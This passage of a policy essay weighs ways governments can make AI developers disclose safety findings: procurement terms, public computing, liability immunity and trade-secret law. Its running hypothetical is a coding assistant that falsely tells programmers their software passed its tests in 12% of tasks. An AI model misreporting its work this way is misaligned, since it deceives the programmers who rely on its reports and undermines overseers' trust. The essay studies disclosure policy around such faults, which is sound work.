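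Outsiders can't get information about the most capable models this way. A spokesperson for the University of California said that OpenAI's models are more advanced than open-weight ones, and a training change that works on Llama may not work on a much larger system. Outsiders could run the 1,000 tasks on a commercial model through its public interface and publish the score, so a company would find it hard to hide a 12% fault rate in a released product from a well-funded university. But they couldn't test unreleased versions or discover how the company had brought the rate down to 3%.

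Public computing is therefore a reasonably good substitute for requiring companies to publish findings about products on sale, but a poor substitute for requiring them to publish methods. It also gives companies a reason to publish their own figures. A developer that knows several universities are about to measure its misreporting rate may prefer to publish the number first, with its own explanation.

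The universities could also use their contracts with AI companies to press for publication. California State University's contracts with OpenAI run through 2029 and are worth about $56 million, well over twice what the community colleges are asking the state to spend on public AI computing next year. OpenAI would gain little from free state computing, but it already receives state money as a supplier.

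## Government purchasing terms

A customer can use a contract to demand information from a supplier without a new law, and a supplier that objects can turn down the sale. California State University could make such demands of OpenAI. The federal government already makes them, to a limited extent, of companies that sell it large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants.

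The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI purchasing in 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers AI purchases in general, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) covers LLMs. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, added a standard contract clause. An agency that uses these terms well could learn a good deal about a model's faults, but neither memorandum requires the vendor to publish anything.

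### What a vendor has to hand over

M-26-04 carries out an executive order by President Trump against "woke AI". Most of the argument about it concerns political bias, but it also requires contracts to address whether a model is "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information". A programmer who asks the coding assistant whether the software passed its tests is seeking factual information, so the 12% rate of false reports is relevant to a federal contract even if nobody considers it a catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave out a lot because they focus on catastrophic risk.

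Agencies must request four things whenever they set out to buy an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles.

Only the system card is likely to contain safety results, and frontier developers usually publish one anyway. If the company left the 12% out of its card, the agency would receive the same incomplete document as everyone else.

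An agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it. OMB suggests requesting the training steps that affect factual accuracy, the results and methods of bias tests, and benchmark scores for honesty. In the coding case, those requests would cover misreporting rates and some account of the training change. But they are optional, and OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data". The company would probably treat its training method as sensitive and offer a sentence or two instead.

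Agencies also buy many models through resellers, who may know little more than the agency does about how a model was trained. OMB accepts that the information available will then depend on the developer's willingness to help. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The problem with existing contracts is a little less serious than it sounds, because agencies should add the new terms before extending them. The criticism of self-evaluation is harder to answer from M-26-04 alone, because vendors choose which tests to run before an agency can ask for the scores.

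### What an agency can test for itself

M-25-22 partly makes up for this. Agencies must test a system before they buy it, to the greatest extent practicable, and their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations they must use their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see, so that it can't train its model to do well on the test.

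An agency could write 1,000 coding tasks and run them for about $420 in computing, at the chip price assumed earlier. If its tasks resembled the company's, it would find about 30 false reports. It could not measure the earlier version's 12% rate, because the company sells only the retrained model. The agency would have to ask the company for that figure, and it would ask only if it suspected that an earlier version was worse.

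Agencies may instead let the vendor do the testing. In that case, OMB wants results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The vendor might have to hand over its test tasks, scoring code and transcripts, which California does not require in transparency reports.

Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 for those systems where they can. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies and common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors. These terms therefore do not cover some of the government's most sensitive uses of AI.

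### GSA's contract clause

GSA published its first draft clause in March 2026 and put the final version into effect on 19 October. It moved this fast by using a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that binds its contracting staff before any formal rulemaking. GSA (2026), a memo to those staff, sets out the procedure. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into regulation, so a later administration could remove the clause about as easily as GSA added it. M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

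The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It would cover a coding assistant for government programmers, but generally not a model that a contractor uses only in its own back office.

Several of the final terms would help an agency catch false test reports. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, systems that work in several steps must also give the agency a summary of the steps they record. If an assistant reports that software passed its tests but the record shows no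 test run, the agency can identify the false report without knowing anything about the model's internal reasoning.

Vendors must also give the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, 30 days' notice of a material change such as a replacement model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that they must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. The 12% probably isn't a violation, because the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy, and a company that found a fault and cut it to 3% before selling the model has arguably made them. The company might volunteer both figures to the agency as proof.

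The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have obtained the 12% fault rate more directly. It would have required vendors to provide existing documents on a model's known limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance whenever the government asked. By June, GSA had added a trade secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exception would protect the training change more than the fault rate, which is harder to justify as a trade secret.

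### Who gets to read it

Federal purchasing rules allow some information to be shared within the government. Under M-25-22, a contract may not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its model or the results of those tests. GSA must also maintain an online repository of purchasing tools and advice for agencies, but only the executive branch can use it.

The March draft would have barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents unless a law specifically required it. A journalist could still file a freedom of information request, but federal law exempts confidential commercial information, so the company would have a good argument for keeping the documents secret.

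The information that agencies must publish is mostly about themselves. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires an annual public inventory of their AI uses. According to National Law Review, they must also publish their risk determinations for "high-impact" AI and any waivers from the minimum safeguards, with reasons. The inventory might show that an agency uses the coding assistant, but not how often the assistant misreports.

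| From the coding case | The agency that buys the model | The public |
|---|---|---|
| The 12% before retraining | If it asks, or if the system card includes it | Only if the company chooses to publish it |
| The 3% after retraining | Yes, approximately, if it runs its own tests | Only if the company or the agency chooses to publish it |
| The training change | Perhaps a short description | Nothing required |
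| Tasks, scoring code and transcripts | Perhaps, if the vendor does the testing | Nothing required |

A buyer with this information can reject the assistant or have people rerun its tests. Other customers, who may be using the same model for hospital or banking software, learn nothing from the agency's precautions.

### Using a contract to require publication

An agency could close that gap with one more condition. For example, it might buy a coding assistant only from a company that publishes its misreporting rate for every version it evaluated, along with the number of tasks and how it chose them. The company would then have to publish both the 12% and the 3%, but could keep its training change secret. A condition tied to the product would also be easier to defend than one covering all of a company's research, though the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak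 through contracts.

OMB's memoranda already contain a less strict version. An agency can consider the disclosures under M-26-04 when it compares bids, provided it says so in advance. OMB also lists practices that agencies can reward because they make it easier to change suppliers, including good documentation of testing scripts and open-source licences for models and datasets. If an agency scored bids out of 100 and reserved 10 points for published safety evaluations, a company that published nothing and scored 82 on everything else would lose to one that scored 76 and earned all 10, for a total of 86. The company that published nothing would still win if it scored 88 on everything else.

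GSA's final clause also offers a small reward for openness. Contractors do not have to pass on its foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, such a model's architecture, parameters, training code and datasets must all be publicly available, so publishing only the weights is not enough. A developer that met this definition would have revealed its training change, but a company would not give away a valuable secret to reduce a contractor's paperwork.

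The simplest approach may be for agencies to publish their own test results. The public would get the 3%, or something close to it, and the vendor would not have to write anything. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results, so GSA would do well to state expressly that agencies may do so. Its clause already overrides conflicting commercial terms.

States could use their contracts in the same way even if the FRONTIER Act passed, because its preemption clause exempts their purchasing terms. California might still be able to require the figure from its suppliers when it could no longer require it from developers in general. In Europe, a ministry that bought the assistant would probably need its own contract terms to see the 12%, even if the figure were in the AI Office's confidential model report.

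### How much bargaining power does the government have?

Federal contracts are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if paid in full in one year, such a contract would be at most 4% of annual revenue for a developer above the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold.

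However, a company deciding whether to accept a publication condition would weigh its profit on the contract, rather than the contract's share of its revenue, against the cost of publishing. In the earlier example, publishing the training change cost the company $5 million. At a 20% profit margin on government work, any contract worth more than $25 million would justify publishing that one method. At the same margin, California State University's $56 million contracts would earn OpenAI about $11 million in profit, enough to cover the cost of publishing two such methods.

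A broad condition would fail the same test. If the company had to publish 20 methods at $5 million each, it would need a contract worth $500 million to break even. The profit margin is a guess, and a company might accept a loss for the prestige of a federal contract or refuse a profitable one to avoid setting a precedent. On these figures, though, governments should probably ask for specific results rather than a company's whole research programme.

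GSA's negotiations with industry are better evidence of bargaining power than any estimate. The March draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", barred models from refusing requests because of their developers' policies, and banned foreign AI components. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the June version's narrower licence and better protection for intellectual property, but still wanted changes. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA then replaced most of that language with the duty to make reasonable efforts.

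GSA also capped a vendor's liability for the cost of removing its system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. But it kept its right to test models and strengthened its right to suspend them, which the June draft had limited to the time needed to fix a problem. Vendors were most successful at protecting their property and limiting their liability, while the government kept powers it could use without access to vendors' secrets. If that pattern held, a rule letting agencies publish their own test results would have a better chance than one forcing companies to publish their methods.

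One of GSA's concessions could make it harder to apply the clause to model developers. Its requirements now extend to subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia asked for. If a contractor runs an open-weight coding model on its own servers, the model's developer may never handle that data. The developer would then have no obligations to the agency under the clause, and the contractor would be responsible for a model whose training it knows little about.

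The government's position also weakens once its staff depend on a product. Suppose an agency has 2,000 programmers using the assistant, and each would lose five hours of work a week for ten weeks after switching to another. If the agency suspended the assistant, it would lose 100,000 hours of work, and the vendor would know that. M-25-22 is meant to limit this dependence by requiring terms that make it easier to switch, and GSA's clause requires vendors to help agencies export their data in standard formats. Portable data helps, but staff would still have to learn how the new model behaves, and the agency would have to test it from scratch.

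An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when several companies want the work, and again when it decides whether to renew. If one company refuses to publish its misreporting rate and two others agree, the agency can buy from one of the two. If all the leading developers refuse, the agency has to drop the condition or accept a weaker model. An agency that needs the best available model for cyber defence would probably drop the condition.

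## Liability protection in exchange for disclosure

Governments can also reward a company for publishing safety research by protecting it from lawsuits. Two American bills proposed such protection in 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers immunity from some claims if they published detailed documents about their models. California's SB 813 would have protected developers whose models passed a private certifier's review, but legislators removed that protection before the bill became law.

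### How safety research becomes evidence

Suppose a customer of the company in the coding case releases faulty software because the assistant reported that the software had passed its tests. To win a negligence suit, the customer has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company knew about the danger. If the company had published the 12% rate, the customer's lawyers could quote it in their first filing and later argue to a jury that the company should not have kept selling the assistant.

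Keeping the figure secret protects a developer less than it seems to, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a lawsuit begins. Meta's own studies of how its platforms affected teenagers and other users became important evidence before juries, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. Plaintiffs in the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI over its chatbot's allegedly "sycophantic design" are likely to seek safety evaluations and records of attempts to make the model misbehave, according to National Law Review. Considering legal risk alone, a developer is therefore safest if it never runs the 1,000 coding tasks.

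Testing can also help a defendant. The same article, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026), predicts that companies with "robust, documented, iterative safety testing" will be in a better position in court. A company that found a 12% fault rate and cut it to 3% before selling the model would have a fairly good defense before a jury, while one that found the same rate and did nothing would have a very weak one. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably discourages companies most from publishing faults they have not fixed, which are the ones customers most need to know about.

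### What the RISE Act would protect

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must have a licence or similar government authorisation, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgement. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, gives physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples.

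False test reports would count as errors under the bill, but the immunity would not cover most customers of a coding assistant because most programmers don't need a licence. It could cover a licensed engineer who used the assistant to write control software for a client's water-treatment plant. If the software failed and contaminated the water, the assistant's developer would apparently be immune no matter who sued, because the bill does not limit the immunity to claims by the client. People who fell ill would have to sue the engineer or the plant instead.

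To qualify, the developer must release three things:

- a public model card, which describes the sources of training data, the evaluation methods, the model's performance and limitations, and the safeguards, at least as rigorously as other companies in the industry do;
- a public model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation, any document of principles used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers for training;
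- clear documentation for professionals on the model's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

In the coding case, the model card would probably have to include the 3% rate and explain how the company measured it. If the company had retrained the model before selling it, the card could leave out the 12% rate, which came from a version the company never sold.

If the company had reduced misreporting in training by telling its raters to penalise false test reports, the RISE Act would require it to publish those instructions. The bill allows redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and the company must justify each one in writing. It would struggle to argue that making an engineer's assistant honest about tests has nothing to do with safety. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let companies redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". If the company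 had instead rewritten its scoring code or collected new training examples, the change might fall outside the RISE Act's definition of a specification. The RISE Act also would not require it to release the tasks or transcripts.

A developer gets no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and can still be sued under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after the deadline.

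Suppose the company discovers the 12% after release. If it says nothing, it is still immune for an accident on day 20 unless it was reckless, but it can be sued for an accident on day 40 that a warning would have prevented. The 30 days run from discovery, so a company that doesn't test for misreporting faces no deadline, although it could lose its immunity if its model card was less rigorous than its competitors'. The bill does not explicitly require the company to fix the fault.

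Lummis says the bill does not create "blanket immunity", and its text supports her. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup.

### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

State Senator Jerry McNerney's *California Senate Bill SB813* (California Legislature, 2025), in its 26 March 2025 version, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have told the certifier about the risks they detected, their incidents and their efforts to reduce risk. The certifier would have sent the state an annual report with aggregated results. A developer could therefore have gained liability protection by disclosing the 12% to the certifier without the public learning of it.

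The protection shrank with each major revision:

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to every claim except intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | None |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

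*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill in April, describes the first version as giving "near total immunity". That version would have protected the developer and any company or person using a certified model, even if they were negligent. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that protected only developers.

That presumption would have done little for a company with an embarrassing finding, because a plaintiff who had the 12% figure could have offered it as evidence that the company was careless. It would have helped most if a company had no such findings, so it gave companies little reason to look for faults.

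By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption either. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, though its cost estimate still refers to the presumption. The trade group TechNet, which had opposed the bill from the start, complained that it lacked "clear incentives". In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a bill that would set standards for AI audits and specify that failure to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

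Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity and no presumption. It keeps the clause about missed standards, which denies plaintiffs a shortcut to proving liability, and adds the clause that makes an audit relevant in court. A company could tell the jury that it had hired an auditor, but the plaintiff could still ask what the auditor had found, and nothing in the law keeps the 12% out of court. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the audit clause may change very little. It will also have little effect at first, because the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations.

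### When immunity pays for disclosure

A rough calculation shows what a bargain like the RISE Act's might do. Suppose the company discovers the 12% after release, and all its customers are licensed engineers, so the immunity applies. Assume that:

- the fault has a 20% chance of causing one accident with $50 million in damages;
- retraining the model costs $2 million and cuts that chance to 5%;
- publishing the fault costs $0.5 million in lost sales;
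- after an accident, plaintiffs win 30% of the time if the company kept quiet and 80% of the time if it published.

Without protection, a company that neither discloses nor fixes the fault has an expected cost of 0.20 × 0.30 × $50 million, or $3 million. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars, with the cheapest in bold.

| Legal rule | Quiet, not fixed | Quiet, fixed | Published, not fixed | Published, fixed |
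|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.00 | **2.75** | 8.50 | 4.50 |
| Immunity for publishing | 3.00 | 2.75 | **0.50** | 2.50 |
| Immunity for publishing and fixing | 3.00 | 2.75 | 8.50 | **2.50** |
| Published report kept out of court | 3.00 | **2.75** | 3.50 | 3.25 |

Without liability protection, the company fixes the fault but doesn't publish it. If publishing alone earns immunity, the company publishes the fault and leaves it in place, so the public learns about the 12%, but the expected damage from accidents rises from $2.5 million to $10 million. If the company must also fix the fault to earn immunity, it publishes the fault and fixes it.

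Publication would prevent some accidents, because engineers who read about the fault would rerun their tests. But the warning would have to cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 5% to keep people as safe as the quiet repair did. Publishing an unrepaired fault might also drive customers away, and if the company lost more than $2.5 million in sales as a result, it would retrain the model even with full immunity.

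The RISE Act's exception for recklessness would also give the company a reason to fix the fault. Plaintiffs could argue that the company was reckless because it knew about the fault and could have fixed it for $2 million, but didn't. On these figures, the company would retrain the model if it expected that argument to succeed in more than 20% of cases. However, recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and the company could point to its published warning.

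Immunity is easiest to defend when nobody knows how to fix the fault. The company would then publish as long as publishing cost it less than $3 million in sales, and it could not neglect a repair because none would be available. But it would still have less reason to look for a repair.

### The case against immunity

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes any exchange of liability protection for disclosure. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that complying with a federal regime should not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That principle would rule out the RISE Act's immunity, as well as both of SB 813's early protections if Congress copied them.

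The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the fullest objections to liability protection. It describes a hypothetical company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis also warns that companies using certified models would have a reason not to examine them, because what they learned might be used to show intentional misconduct. A law meant to encourage disclosure could therefore discourage research. Certifiers might also lower their standards to compete for business.

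Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would not publish voluntarily. If immunity ends a case before the plaintiff can demand documents such as transcripts, nobody outside the company reads them. This is a serious drawback for a policy meant to increase disclosure, particularly if the public gets only a model card in return.

Victims may lose less from liability protection than it appears, because plaintiffs already often struggle to prove their claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it difficult to establish who should be liable for harm. But the paper proposes to address this with duties to document safety work, which would make lawsuits easier to decide without taking away anyone's right to sue.

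### Keeping the report out of court

A narrower law could let victims sue but stop them from using the published report as evidence, a protection lawyers call an evidentiary privilege. Similarly, in the United States, plaintiffs seeking damages over an air accident may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, although they can gather other evidence.

Federal courts also have a rule that generally bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. If the company retrained its model after a customer's accident, the customer could not cite the retraining as proof of a defect. But the rule does not protect improvements made before the accident, and it would not clearly cover the 12% measurement.

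In the table, if the report can't be used in court, the company still has a reason to fix the fault, but it does not publish because doing so would cost it $0.5 million in sales. A privilege would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to publish, because it would reduce what the company loses by complying. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 813 includes such a privilege.

The table's assumption that a privilege would return plaintiffs' chances of winning to 30% is also optimistic, because their lawyers could still read the report and then ask for the transcripts behind it. Congress could extend the privilege to the transcripts, but companies might then attach damaging documents to a published report to keep them away from juries. Protecting only the report would be better, though publishing would still carry some legal risk.

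### Protecting outside researchers

People also use the term "safe harbor" for a rule that would stop AI companies from punishing outside researchers who test their models. Unlike the RISE Act or an antitrust exemption, this rule would not protect the companies themselves.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing claims under laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's planned rewards for finding security weaknesses in AI models to cover unsafe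 behaviour. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

Klyman and colleagues claim that more testing brings no additional safety risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a published method for defeating a model's safeguards can help people who would not have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues do limit the liability protection to research that follows strict good-faith rules, which could require researchers to warn the company before they publish.

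In the coding case, a protected researcher could run the 1,000 tasks on the assistant and publish the result without fear of a ban. A company selling the faulty version could no longer count on keeping the fault secret. If outside testing raised plaintiffs' chances of winning to 80% even when the company said nothing, leaving the fault alone would cost $8 million, while fixing it would cost $4 million, including the retraining. Fixing the fault would save the company $4 million, compared with $0.25 million when nobody outside the company could find it.

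## Pesticide, chemical and drug studies: disclosure laws and trade secrets

Pesticide and drug companies, like AI developers, pay for research that can embarrass them, and governments have made them disclose it for decades. American pesticide law lets the public read the safety studies behind a product on sale. Newer laws on clinical trials and food make companies announce some studies before anyone knows the results. Pesticide and tobacco companies argued in court that the government was taking their trade secrets, and an AI developer would probably say the same about an order to publish its training methods.

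### What pesticide law makes public

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a manufacturer generally can't sell a pesticide in the United States until it has submitted test data and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered the product. Since 1978, the law's disclosure section, titled *Protection of trade secrets and other information* in the U.S. Code, has given the public access to the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide, even if the study contains trade secrets.

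The section protects manufacturing and quality control processes, along with details of inert ingredients, such as the solvents that dilute the active chemical. EPA can still release this information if it finds that people or the environment would otherwise face an unreasonable risk. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to stop the release.

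This division works well for the coding case. The 12% and 3% rates of misreported tests are results, and how the company chose and scored the 1,000 tasks is methodology, so the public could read about both. The training change is closest to a manufacturing process, so the company could keep it secret. SB 53 requires only a summary of results, which might omit both rates.

However, the public's right covers only pesticides that EPA has registered at some point. EPA says companies may be able to keep pending registrations confidential. Monsanto marketed about one in every 10,000 chemicals it tested, and it would not have had to disclose its studies of the rest. An AI developer could argue that the version of its model with the 12% fault was also a rejected candidate. An AI law modelled on FIFRA would therefore have to treat earlier versions of a model as the same product.

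FIFRA also restricts how competitors can use studies, even those they are allowed to read. For ten years after EPA registers a new active ingredient, a competitor needs the original company's permission to rely on its data when registering a product. For most other data, a competitor can rely on a study within 15 years of its submission only by offering to pay for it. If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one, and EPA doesn't delay the competitor's registration in the meantime.

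Foreign sales get separate protection, because a rival could use the same data to win approval abroad. EPA may not knowingly give a company's data to anyone who works for a business that makes or sells pesticides in other countries, unless the company consents or the data is relevant to certain public proceedings. People who ask to see the data must affirm that they aren't collecting it for such a business, and EPA tells the company who asked.

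Every leading AI developer sells abroad, so a similar rule would let a university read the company's tasks and transcripts but keep them from Google and OpenAI. One careless reader could still post the files online, but the rule would give access to far more critics than Anthropic's arrangement with six METR employees does, and it would protect the company better than ordinary publication.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

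Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its pesticide data when it challenged the 1978 rules. It argued that publishing the data and letting competitors use it both violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) is still the US Supreme Court's only ruling on whether the government has taken a trade secret.

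The Court agreed that a trade secret is property if state law protects it as such. This included Monsanto's health and safety data, because competitors could use the studies too. A company loses its property right once it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it, and it has no such right in information the whole industry already knows.

To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts look at the character of the government's action, its economic impact and the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The last of these decided the case. The Court asked what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted each set of data:

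| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA made no promise about health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes, if Monsanto had marked them as secrets and did not get adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | EPA could disclose the data and let others rely on them | No |

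Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the data submitted before 1972. A general criminal law already barred officials from leaking trade secrets, so she thought Monsanto had every reason to expect confidentiality. The majority replied briefly that a company in a heavily regulated industry of great public concern should have known the government might decide to allow disclosure.

The Court reasoned that Monsanto had submitted its newest data in exchange for a registration. The company knew the conditions when it submitted the studies, and those conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. If it valued secrecy more than registration, it could sell the product only in other countries.

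The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether the public needed more than EPA's approval and the label, which the trial judge had thought were enough. It added that disclosure can be a check on EPA itself. This supports publishing evidence as well as an evaluator's verdict. The Court also accepted that helping competitors can be a public use, since it saves them from repeating costly research and lets more of them enter the market.

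Even a taking would not have stopped EPA. Monsanto's remedy was to sue the federal government for money afterwards.

### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's formulas by chemical analysis, and said that the lists would make copying much easier. They sued before submitting any lists.

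The tobacco companies won in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Judge Juan Torruella gave two reasons why the Monsanto ruling did not save the Massachusetts law. Monsanto had already submitted its data under known rules, whereas Massachusetts was trying to make companies disclose secrets they still held. Monsanto had also received a registration and a period of exclusive use, while the tobacco companies would get only permission to keep selling a legal product, which he did not regard as a valuable government benefit.

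Torruella also doubted that complete ingredient lists would do much for public health. Texas collected such lists in confidence, and Minnesota required companies to disclose their use of a few harmful substances. The companies had accepted both arrangements, as well as another part of the Massachusetts law that required them to report each brand's nicotine yield and let the state publish it. In the terms of the coding case, they accepted disclosure of a finding, the nicotine yield, but fought disclosure of a method, the ingredient list.

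The ruling is weaker than its result suggests, because the three judges split three ways. Holland & Knight (2004), a law firm, notes that the dissenting judge accepted Torruella's three-part test, while the judge who agreed with Torruella's result did not adopt it. The firm also notes that the court blocked the law instead of awarding money.

More recently, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached the opposite result in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon makes drug companies report on their prices and lets a state agency publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that every such publication would be a taking. The agency had never published any of the thousands of secrets that companies had claimed. The court accepted that the secrets were property but refused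 to rule that publishing them would always be a taking, because the harm would depend on what the agency released. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed with this outcome. According to the court's summary, he thought that Oregon's long-standing public interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy.

PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling means a drug company can never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets. That looks overstated, since the ruling leaves room for a claim about a particular disclosure. But PhRMA raises the important question of whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the Court asked the federal government for its views. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade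 secret disclosure questions*, notes that the case could affect compelled disclosure in many other industries.

### The 12% and the training change in court

An AI developer required to publish a finding would have a weak takings claim. The US Supreme Court said in a footnote that if disclosure revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fell, there would be no taking of a trade secret, because the company would lose money from customers valuing the product less, not from a rival gaining its secret. If publishing the 12% figure cost the developer $0.5 million in sales, as in the earlier example on liability, the developer would probably have to bear the loss.

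The tasks, scoring code and transcripts are less clear-cut. A rival could use them to test and improve its own assistant, much as a pesticide maker could use Monsanto's studies. The company would have a stronger claim if a law made it publish all 1,000 tasks than if the law required only the rate, the sample size and a description of how it chose the tasks.

The training change is the strongest candidate for protection because it gives the company an advantage over rivals that publication would permanently end. Compensation would cover the lost advantage, about $5 million in the earlier example. The Constitution would allow a federal order to publish, but taxpayers would have to pay that compensation, so the order would amount to a compulsory purchase.

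The government could avoid paying compensation if the company had published the method in exchange for a benefit. Incentives therefore raise far less of a takings problem than mandates. A developer that reveals its rater instructions to gain the RISE Act's immunity, or its training code to get free public computing, has chosen to make the trade.

A mandate is harder to describe as an exchange, because SB 53 and similar measures don't license anything. They require disclosures from companies that are already allowed to sell their models. Torruella's reasoning would count against a state that demanded training methods on those terms, and so would *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled for farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court described Monsanto's benefit as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals and would not treat the ordinary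 sale of raisins as a similar privilege. A developer would say that selling a coding assistant is also ordinary commerce, while a government would reply that the same model might help someone build a weapon, which makes it look more like a pesticide.

Timing would matter too. A company that invented its training method before any disclosure law existed can say that it expected to keep the method secret. Its complaint would be weaker if it invented the method after Congress had announced that developers must publish such things, though Torruella rejected the idea that a legislature can erase property rights just by giving notice.

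Promises of confidentiality can also limit what a later government can disclose. SB 53 exempts developers' reports on internal use from the public records law, and the FRONTIER Act would protect much of what companies send to its new federal regulator. Suppose the company describes its training change in a protected report in 2028, and in 2030 legislators decide to make such reports public. The company would compare its position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978, when an explicit promise of confidentiality made disclosure a potential taking. A legislature that wants to be able to publish such reports later should say from the start when it may do so.

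These arguments are untested for AI safety research, although xAI has made a takings claim against a California law on training data. Based on existing cases, trade secrets are a serious objection to forcing companies to publish their methods without paying them, but a weak objection to forcing them to publish fault rates.

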